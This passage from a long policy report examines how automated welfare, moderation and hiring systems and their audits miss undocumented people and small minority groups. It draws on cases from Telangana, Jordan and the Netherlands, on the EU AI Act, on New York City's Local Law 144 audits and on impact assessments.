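Demand has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, which overlaps with the earlier period by six months. People and organisations found out about the Centre, and it widened the range of cases it would take. These are more plausible reasons for the growth than platforms becoming so much worse in such a short time.

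### Faster routes for organisations

In the year to March 2026, three organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed content, at least a third of the total. All three complained about hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed, with the Belgium-based Media Diversity Institute Global in 67%, and with the Polish association NEVER AGAIN in 64%. Most of digiQ's cases involved Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. Many of these posts attacked Roma, migrants, or religious minorities.

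The organisations chose which posts to submit, so digiQ's higher rate may only mean that it chose more carefully, not that platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish. If digiQ has already reported a post, a Roma family in eastern Slovakia does not have to find the Centre or fill in a form in English. The post may still stay up, though. The Centre knew of only a handful of cases among these 1,000 or so in which a platform had carried out its decision.

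Meta gives its Trusted Partners a quicker way to report harmful posts and difficult cases, by contacting the company directly. These partners are non-governmental organisations, humanitarian agencies and human rights researchers from 113 countries. The Oversight Board became concerned about uneven response times after a case about gang violence in Haiti. According to the Board, Meta then raised the share of reports it resolved within five days from 69% in the second quarter of 2022 to 81% two years later, even though partners were sending four times as much content. Individuals who used Appeals Centre Europe waited 65 days on average. The two services do different jobs, but a family facing threats would be much better off with access to a Trusted Partner.

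The DSA has a comparable arrangement for illegal content. National regulators can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise and is independent of the platforms, and the platforms must give its reports priority. Individuals cannot apply. Users may also authorise an association to exercise their rights under the Act, but it must be a non-profit properly constituted under the law of a member state.

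These rules exist for good reasons. Platforms receive huge numbers of false and malicious reports, and an organisation with a name and a track record is easier to trust than an anonymous account. For a minority whose language no platform handles well, a competent organisation may help more than translated forms. But a few hundred Romani speakers who keep in touch through a chat group could not become a trusted flagger, or act for one another under the Act, until they had registered as an association or persuaded an existing one to take up their case.

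Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave posts by high-profile users extra review before taking them down, so many of these users never needed to appeal. The Oversight Board criticised the programme as unfair to ordinary users and made 32 recommendations. Meta has since changed how it chooses users for the programme and shortened the review delays, which had left harmful posts by famous people online for days. Someone who posts in Kikuyu to a few hundred followers is unlikely to be included, so her first chance to explain what a word means comes after Meta has removed the post.

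## How does a person without papers contest an automated decision?

Appealing to Meta takes little more than an account, but appealing the loss of a state benefit usually requires documents. A missing or mistaken document may be the reason the person lost the benefit.

Suppose a pension office's software checks every applicant's date of birth against a population register. It finds no entry for a woman whose parents never registered her birth, so the office refuses her a pension. The appeal form asks for a birth certificate or an identity number, and she can get neither without an entry in the register. The office treats her appeal as incomplete and never considers her age. The software worked as intended, and a clerk with a paper register might have refused her too. Automation lets the office check more databases and do so without anyone meeting her.

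A wrong record can be as hard to contest as a missing one. If a database links a claimant to a stranger's car, she has to prove that she doesn't own it, and the evidence is in the stranger's file.

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates reported by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes e-commerce in developing countries. The estimate was 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. Some of the drop since 2017 may come from a change of method, because the World Bank began relying mainly on survey answers for adults in 2022. For children, it uses birth registration rates. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* notes that many of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered.

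The estimate doesn't measure how many people software has turned away. People with no identity documents may never reach an automated decision, so the best-documented cases involve people who had papers but whose records were wrong or incomplete.

### Telangana

In 2016 the Indian state of Telangana began using a system called Samagra Vedika to check who could receive subsidised food. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, the software searches as many as 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible, such as owning a four-wheeled vehicle or a shop. Names and addresses vary between databases, so it has to estimate whether two entries refer to the same person. If it finds a close enough match, it marks the family as ineligible. Officials can overrule it, but only by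 supplying reasons and evidence.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. The authorities cancelled her food card in 2016, then took four years to reject her renewal application. The software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong, but then told her that her family's income was too high, which the investigation found was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

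Bee had papers, including a 2006 card certifying her household as poor. But to win an appeal, she had to find information about someone else's car, and even that was not enough.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India took up a petition about 1.9 million cards that the state had cancelled without a hearing. It ordered officials to check all of them in the field (Supreme Court of India, 2022). The state received 491,899 applications for a fresh check. It had processed 205,734 by July 2022 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

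Nobody knows how many of the other cancellations were wrong. If the 7.5% rate held for all the applications, about 37,000 families would get their cards back. If it also held for the roughly 1.4 million cards that nobody asked the state to recheck, the total would be about 143,000. The rate for those cards could be lower, because the families who applied may have had stronger cases, or higher, because the poorest families may have been the least likely to hear about the order. Some approvals could also reflect a change in a family's circumstances since the cancellation.

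The state had earlier said that it linked a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of matches. The investigation presents the 7.5% as proof that the true error rate was much higher, but that figure is a share of families who asked for a recheck, not a share of matches.

Software with a low error rate can still wrongly exclude many people. Suppose 5 million families hold cards and 100,000 of them secretly own cars. Software that catches 95% of the car owners and wrongly tags 2% of everyone else would tag 95,000 families correctly and 98,000 wrongly. The state could truthfully call it 98% accurate, yet more than half the families it cut off would have done nothing wrong. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the investigation that governments have a reason to tolerate such mistakes, because they must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

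The software caused the false match in Bee's case, but officials gave her no notice, made no home visit and found a new reason to refuse her when the first proved wrong. The software also can't have caused all 1.86 million cancellations, because the count starts two years before the food scheme adopted it. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in Telangana, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that the older system depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The problem he described is real. Maher Bee, another woman who was refused a card because of a car her family doesn't own, told the investigation that she buys subsidised rice from dealers who divert it.

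In November 2023 Telangana's High Court said Maher Bee would be eligible whenever the government issued new ration cards. Two months later the state invited applications and used the same technology to check them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

### Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched the Takaful programme in 2019 with World Bank support, and the programme pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) at New York University. The Fund first screens out households that don't meet basic conditions. An algorithm then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators and ranks them from poorest to richest, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*. The Fund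 pays the families ranked poorest, and how many it pays depends on its budget.

A ranking is harder to contest than a fixed rule. A family can lose its payment without any mistake in its file, because other families look poorer or the budget has shrunk. Even if the family proves that one indicator is wrong, it may move up the list and still not reach the cutoff.

Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants, officials and activists for a 2023 report, and concluded that the algorithm was depriving people of their right to social security. The Intercept (2023) reported that the programme had excluded people who were hungry or behind on rent. Interviews can show how families lose out, but they can't measure how many do. The World Bank replied that the programme was a lifeline for Jordan's poorest people, according to Texas Public Radio (2023). Both could be right, since a formula can send most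 of the money to poor families and still miss many other poor families. The software played a bigger part here than in Telangana because its ranking largely decides who gets paid. But even a perfect ranking would turn poor families away if the budget were too small.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software probably played the smallest part in the most famous case, the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the affair to an algorithm meant to catch cheats. The authority did use a risk model that gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality, but the model only selected files for officials to examine. Some parents came under suspicion only because investigators distrusted their childminding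 agency.

Officials then asked for contracts, invoices and proof that parents had paid their own share of the cost. Parents who could not document a small part of that share could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so an appeal usually failed because of the same missing paper that had prompted the demand for repayment. The court later apologised to the victims (DutchNews, 2026).

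The compensation scheme required much less from parents. In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent €30,000 as soon as possible, and more to those whose individual cases justified it, according to the Allowance Restoration Organisation's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*. More than 69,000 parents registered, and their confirmation letter said they didn't have to do anything yet. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament that it had assessed all of these cases by the end of 2025. According to an undated DutchNews headline, the government has acknowledged over 33,000 families as victims. By early 2024 the state had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts.

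Making it easier to claim under the Dutch compensation scheme also led to mistaken payments. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims had received €30,000 or more, despite warnings from officials, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If so, the mistaken payments came to at least €600 million. NRC relied on seven people close to the process and on internal emails and memos, so the number is less firm than an audit's would be. Taxpayers bore the loss from these mistakes, whereas in Telangana the harm fell on families with bad records.

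The scheme has not satisfied everyone it was meant for either. In April 2026, parents seeking more than €30,000 were worried about an approaching deadline, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal Still Ongoing as Affected Parents Face New Uncertainty* (2026).

### Can digital identity bring people in?

Supporters of digital identity schemes argue that the remedy is to issue papers to people who lack them. A woman with no birth certificate could enrol once and use her new number to claim benefits and open a bank account. *Global Progress in Identification*, from the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), says Thailand could pay emergency aid quickly because it had linked identity numbers to bank accounts. This is good evidence that the link helps people who have one, but it doesn't measure what happened to people who didn't. The article also says that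 women, rural communities and less educated people are still the most likely to be excluded, and that 2.9 billion people have no digital identity they can use online.

An identity number also doesn't show that its holder qualifies for benefits. India linked benefits to Aadhaar, a biometric identity number, to stop people from claiming under false names. Because Aadhaar couldn't show whether a family was poor enough to qualify, several states added systems like Samagra Vedika.

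Linking an Aadhaar number to a ration card can introduce errors. Pathan Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh, linked his after the state made it compulsory. His name disappeared from his card, and his photograph appeared on another card in a city more than 250 kilometres away. The People's Archive of Rural India reported that he had received no rations since October 2016. Before he linked them, a clerk who knew him could have given him his rice.

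People who have documents may also have to prove their identity and eligibility again. In West Bengal, more than 18% of the voting population were summoned to do so during an official review of the electoral roll, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists.

Identity schemes therefore seem to help people enter a system but make them more vulnerable to errors once they are in it. An error does less harm if benefits continue during an appeal. If the state had kept supplying Khan with rice until it corrected his entry, the error would have inconvenienced him rather than left him without rations for years. Continuing benefits would also help some people who don't qualify, as the Dutch scheme did.

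### The rights in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The complainant apparently doesn't need to show any damage, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. But the authority only has to take complaints into account when it supervises the market. Article 85 doesn't entitle her to a ruling on her own case or to the return of a benefit.

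The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, including a decision about access to essential services. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions.

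Bismillah Bee already knew that the software had linked her husband to a car, so an explanation would not have solved her problem. She needed an official who would act on her evidence. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. But the GDPR's protection mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers cases like Telangana's, where an official approves the software's finding.

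Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, did not change that date. But Article 86, like the duty to report serious incidents, depends on a definition of high-risk systems that does not apply until December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. An Article 85 complaint also requires a breach, and most of the duties that a benefits office or its supplier could breach are not yet in force. The delayed rules include the duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, so many would not know to complain.

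The wait may be longer for systems already in use by December 2027. The amended Act covers these only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, including those used for visas and asylum, have until the end of 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

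In some countries it is also unclear where to send a complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that several EU member states had yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems. Only a handful, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the European Commission which office would be their contact point.

Neither right depends on lawful residence, so a person without it can legally use both. But neither article stops the recipient from passing her details to immigration officials, and her request for an explanation goes to the organisation that made the decision, which may be the immigration office. Data protection law limits what officials can do with her details, but she would have little way to check whether they complied. Asking for an explanation is therefore risky for someone who fears deportation.

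Complaining is safer, because legal persons can do it too. A charity could file an Article 85 complaint in its own name about a system that affects many migrants, without identifying any of them. It could not get an explanation of an individual decision that way.

The charity would first have to know that the system existed. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, much of which the public will be able to read. The European Commission's *Article 49* makes an exception for policing, migration, asylum and border control. Systems used in these areas go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Their entries are also shorter and omit what data a system uses and how it works.

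Police have a reason for some of this secrecy, since a suspect who knew which data a system used might be able to avoid detection. That would justify hiding technical details, but a public entry giving only a system's name, owner and purpose would help very few people evade it. Under the current rules, someone refused a benefit should eventually be able to look up the system involved, but someone refused asylum will need a lawyer, journalist or official to find out about it for them.

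## Why do algorithmic audits miss small and unlabelled groups?

Bismillah Bee had to discover for herself that software had linked her husband to another man's car. An algorithmic audit can find a harm that nobody has complained about, because the auditor compares the system's results for everyone it has assessed. Audits should therefore be especially useful to people who are unlikely to complain.

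Algorithmic audits can miss a group for three reasons. Some of its members may never enter the data, like an applicant who gives up on an online form in a language she reads poorly. Others may be in the data without a label for ethnicity, language or legal status, so the auditor can't calculate a result for the group. Or the group may be labelled but have too few members in the data, say 15, for a reliable result. Better labels would address only the second of these problems.

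### How New York City's audits work

New York City has enforced its Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require that commercial algorithms be audited for bias and the audits published. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bases the test on the sex, race and ethnicity categories that employers already report to the federal government.

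The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the main calculation, the impact ratio, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The auditor divides each category's rate by the highest category's rate, so if white men had the highest rate, at 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women would be 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the overall median. The auditor has to calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

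US employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that a tool can fall outside the usual range with no consequence under the law. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells software for these audits.

DCWP's rule counts people as candidates only if they have applied for a specific job and submitted the necessary information in the format the employer requires. Suppose 100 speakers of Haitian Creole start an application, 80 give up at a page in English, and 8 of the remaining 20 get an interview. The auditor would calculate a selection rate of 40%, although only 8% of those who started got an interview. The rule also exempts software that only translates or transcribes. If a program makes errors transcribing an applicant's recorded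 interview because of her accent, those errors may lower her score, but the rule doesn't require an audit of the transcription.

Other applicants are in the data but have no useful label. The rule has seven categories for race and ethnicity and none for language or immigration status. An applicant from southern Mexico whose first language is Mixtec would normally count as Hispanic or Latino, as would an applicant from Madrid. People whose race or sex the employer doesn't know appear only as a total. The rule's sample results include 250 of them and 2,571 people with complete details. The auditor must publish that total but doesn't have to publish how many of the 250 the tool selected, so the published results would look the same if the tool had rejected them all.

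### When a group makes up less than 2% of the data

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This threshold is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, according to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023). In DCWP's sample results, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8 among the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. An auditor could lawfully leave out this ratio, the only one that suggests possible bias, because the 17 women make up 0.7% of the total. But the tool selected seven of them, and if it had selected just one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

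Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 15 of them belong to one group. The tool selects three of the 15 (20%) and 40% of everyone else, which gives the group an impact ratio of 0.5. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 7% to 45%, so the tool might be selecting members of the group less than a fifth as often as other people, or slightly more often. A tool that gave everyone the same 40% chance would still pick three or fewer of the 15 about 9% of the time.

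The best argument for exempting small groups is that chance can distort their ratios. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution about ratios based on very small samples, such as four people. With many employers each auditing a dozen or more categories, chance alone would produce some alarming ratios every year, and employers with fair tools would have to explain them.

The argument supports attaching a warning to such ratios, but not setting a threshold based on a group's share of the data, because reliability depends mainly on how many people are in the group.

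| People assessed | In the group | Selected from the group | 95% interval for the group's rate | Can the auditor omit the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 3 | 7% to 45% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 150 | 30 | 14% to 27% | Yes |
| 168 | 4 | 3 | 30% to 95% | No |

The first two rows are invented. The third comes from an example in DCWP's rule, where three of four Pacific Islander men scored above the median. If the rate for other people is 40%, the second row is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but the auditor can still omit the ratio because the group makes up 1.5% of applicants. The four men make up 2.4% of the applicants in their example, so the auditor has to publish a ratio that means almost nothing.

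When a group falls under the threshold, the auditor must still publish its headcount and selection rate and justify leaving out the ratio, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino therefore overstate the problem when they write that the law "systematically excludes" Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. But they also report that auditors do use the exemption, and anyone scanning a report for ratios below 0.8 will miss the groups it covers. Their census figures for the city include about 15,500 Native Americans and 2,800 Pacific Islanders who are not Hispanic. Both groups are far below 2% of the population, so they will usually be below 2% of applicants too.

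Auditors could get more reliable figures by pooling data, and the rule lets them combine records from several employers that use the same tool. If 20 employers each had the results in the table's first row, the interval for the group's rate would narrow to between 16% and 25%. The auditor could still omit the ratio, because the group would still make up 1.5% of the pooled data. Pooling can also mislead if some employers select a much larger share of their applicants than others, so the auditor would need to compare people within each employer first.

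Even when everyone involved behaves well, an audit is less likely to detect harm to a small group. Suppose a tool selects 20% of a group's members and 40% of other people. An auditor who raises the alarm only if the whole confidence interval for the group's selection rate lies below 40% would do so about two times in five for a group of 15, and almost every time for a group of 150.

### Relying on complaints

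Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* reports that students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The compliance rate is unknown, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders can't tell which of the other 373 should have published an audit.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His office called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so DiNapoli's staff called 311, the city's helpline, to see what happened to complaints made there. Three-quarters of their test calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State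 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP received only two complaints in the two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from RiskTemplate, a commercial blog.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But if most calls are misdirected, complaints will provide little evidence of non-compliance even if it is widespread. When DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits, it found one problem, but DiNapoli's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

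Even a working hotline would receive few complaints about low impact ratios, because an applicant can't work out the ratio from her own rejection. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page about the law, invites people to report employers who used a tool without the required audit. But an applicant must first know that the employer used a tool, and the employer may announce this only in the jobs section of its website.

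DCWP agreed to adopt ten of DiNapoli's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations that nobody had reported. That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and that Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not change the categories or the 2% rule.

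### What happens when developers remove the label

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) published the main findings in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* without naming the country. The model covered 3.9 million children and used 280 variables from seven sets of official records. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for children in the top 5% of estimated risk.

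The developers deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model, but Indigenous children still received higher risk scores. They scored 1.0 on the auditors' scale, about 28% higher than the 0.78 for other children. Other variables can act as proxies for a missing one. For example, predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which would raise scores in any community poorer than average. A higher score could bring a family either help or an unwelcome investigation, so the gap does not prove that the model harmed Indigenous children. But without Indigenous status, the model's own variables could not be used to monitor the gap.

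Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Galdon Clavell and Magaard concluded that the model was probably failing to identify migrant children who needed help. Many of these children have no national identity number, so they are likely to be underrepresented in the data. An auditor looking only for groups with too many alerts might not have seen the lower rate for foreign children as a problem.

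The developers' choice of what to predict made this worse. They tested five possible measures of harm and picked entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, sometimes because the authorities never hear of them. Any of these children who appear in the data are labelled as unharmed.

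The developers also excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The system still scored both groups every month. These children had records, and some were presumably fully documented, but no accuracy figure applied to them.

The auditors recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, but they don't know whether anyone followed the advice. Only the auditors have described the findings, and they had no independent measure of how much danger the migrant children were in. They have stronger evidence that the model scored children it had never been trained on, because that evidence concerns how the developers built the system.

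### How much do missing labels change an audit?

Many organisations have demographic labels for some people but not for others. Tomar (2025) simulated this situation in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, training models on US census survey data to predict things such as income and employment. Tomar hid race and sex labels for between 20% and 100% of people, at random in some runs and more often for minority groups in others. An automated audit then compared five ways of building the model, four of them meant to make it fairer, and recommended one.

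Tomar found that hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Hiding every label changed the recommendation 60.2% of the time, but ties inflated this figure. Two of the five methods need labels to do anything, so without them both produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose among the three identical models by alphabetical order. When Tomar counted the three as one, the figure fell to 43.7%, which is lower than for a rerun with all the labels.

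So the experiment does not support the claim that missing labels distort an audit, but it tested only part of that claim. Tomar hid the labels while building the models but used all of them to measure the results, whereas a real auditor without labels cannot measure the gap between groups. Each rerun also drew a new sample of people, so 53.8% overstates how much the audit varies when the data stay the same. Tomar also dropped any group with fewer than 25 people from the measurements, which would have excluded the 15 job applicants.

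Tomar also checked whether improvements for broad groups harmed smaller groups within them. When a method narrowed a gap between races or between the sexes, it made things worse for some combination of race and sex in 69.9% of cases, but the same test on two runs of an uncorrected model gave 55.0%. Nearly all the difference came from one method, which sets a separate cut-off score for each group. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination, so it hurt people generally rather than one small group.

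The worst-off combination was also unstable, changing in 58.4% of reruns with complete labels and no correction. An auditor who repeats an audit may well name a different small group as the one the system treats worst.

### Searching for bias without labels

Without labels, an auditor can look for clusters of similar people whom a system treats unusually badly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, scored students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming the grant for those living away from their parents. Younger students, vocational students and students living near their parents got higher scores. In 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

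The researchers' software began with all the students in one cluster. It then repeatedly split the cluster whose members' results varied most, grouping students by education, age and distance from their parents. It stopped when further splits would have made the clusters too small. The researchers then used students they had held back to check that the differences between clusters were not due to chance.

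The software grouped 214,599 students into three clusters using data from 2014. DUO's algorithm had rated 50% of the students in the smallest cluster as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. The smallest cluster contained 16% of the students, and vocational students and those living near their parents were overrepresented in it. Holstege and colleagues then used national statistics to estimate that 41% of the students in this cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

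This shows that a search without labels can point to the right cluster, but the test was easy because DUO's algorithm based its scores on the same three characteristics that defined the clusters. Some cluster was bound to score much higher than the rest. Only the national statistics on origin, which are themselves a kind of label, connected that cluster with discrimination. The estimates also imply that just over a third of the students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster, while about half were in the largest one, where the disparity was much less obvious.

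Small groups could not form their own clusters, because the researchers required each cluster to have at least 5,000 students. The statistics would not have helped much either, because they count a student as having a non-European background only if the student or a parent was born outside Europe. A Roma student whose family has lived in the Netherlands for generations would be counted with the Dutch majority.

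A missing record was an advantage for some students. DUO could not calculate a risk for 34,050 students, in some cases because it did not know how far they lived from their parents, and it gave them low priority for checks.

The researchers had no individual labels because EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. There is good reason for this, since data that helps auditors find discrimination can also help officials discriminate, as nationality did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The EU's AI Act allows organisations to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how this exception fits with data protection law.

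DUO's case suggests a workable compromise. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, kept the data on origin in a secure environment and released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten. It published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, because figures for a very small group can reveal who its members are. This protects privacy and still allows audits of large groups, but it does little for the smallest ones. They still face a choice between privacy and being counted, and some may reasonably choose privacy.

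### Which languages and places get tested

To check whether a chatbot or speech recogniser is safe in a given language, an auditor needs test questions or recordings in that language. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that test sets are overwhelmingly in English and a few other widely used languages, and that most African languages have few or none. A chatbot could pass every available safety test and still give dangerous medical advice in Dholuo. Their claim about test sets is a practitioners' judgement, not a count, so it doesn't show how many languages lack tests for which risks.

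Even where tests exist, an average error rate can hide poor performance on a minority dialect. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for everybody, and 5% of the test recordings are in a minority dialect. An update cuts the error rate to 8% for other speakers but raises it to 40% for dialect speakers. The overall rate still improves to 9.6%. Te Hiku Media held back a Māori speech model with a similar fault.

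Independent evaluations of AI systems are rare in much of the world. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. By contrast, a British government study counted 524 firms in the UK that sell checks on AI systems, known as AI assurance.

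Auditors have carried out more audits than the published count includes, since Eticas alone completed two that their commissioners never released. The count also excludes investigations by journalists and campaigners. Eticas has an interest in the subject, because it sells audits and wants the funders of AI projects to require them. But audits are scarce because of restricted access as well as funding. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, the software in Bee's case, and could not get access to it.

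According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Eticas's own evaluations in these regions took place only because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for them, and no law required them. In Buenos Aires, two campaign groups challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives, and in 2022 court-ordered experts established that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. Without a court order or a willing funder, outsiders have to gather their own evidence of what a system does to people, as some communities have begun to do.

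## Whose harms does an impact assessment count?

Officials write an impact assessment before a system has harmed anyone, so they can list a group without waiting for its members to complain or for an auditor to label them. They only have to think of the group, and whether they do depends partly on the form they fill in.

Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) since April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The AIA is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The EU's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment in *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, is not yet binding. The EU postponed it to December 2027 along with other high-risk rules.

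### Impacts and harms

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and three colleagues distinguished the harms people experience from impacts, which are measures that organisations construct to discuss harms and act on them. For example, an assessor cannot record everything a new road will do to the people beside it, so she uses the noise at the nearest house, in decibels, as a proxy for lost sleep.

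Metcalf and his colleagues accepted such measures because officials could hardly compare projects without them, but worried that organisations would choose convenient measures that were too far removed from the harm people suffer. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) adds their second condition, that somebody must be able to compel developers to act on the findings.

On this argument, officials can miss people by leaving their group out of an assessment, or by naming the group but measuring something other than what happens to it. The 2021 paper drew on the history of assessments in other fields and on proposals for AI, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how often assessments go wrong.

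### Where people drop out

The Canadian wording in this table comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) and from the directive that requires the assessment.

| Step | Canada's AIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that make or support a decision about a "client" | High-risk systems used by public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
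| Affected groups | Does the programme serve "equity denied groups"? Which clients will the system hurt most? | "Categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" |
| Consultation | Did officials engage any of ten kinds of outside group, or another? | No requirement |
| Severity | Ratings from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" | A description of the specific risks of harm |
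| Publication | Final results, in English and French | Results go to the market surveillance authority |

The scope of an impact assessment excludes some people before officials consider harms to any group. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an impact assessment covers decisions and related assessments about a client. Someone who abandons an online application because she cannot read it may never become a client. In the EU, a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with high-risk software would not have to assess the software's effect on their rights, because Article 27 of the AI Act applies to few private companies.

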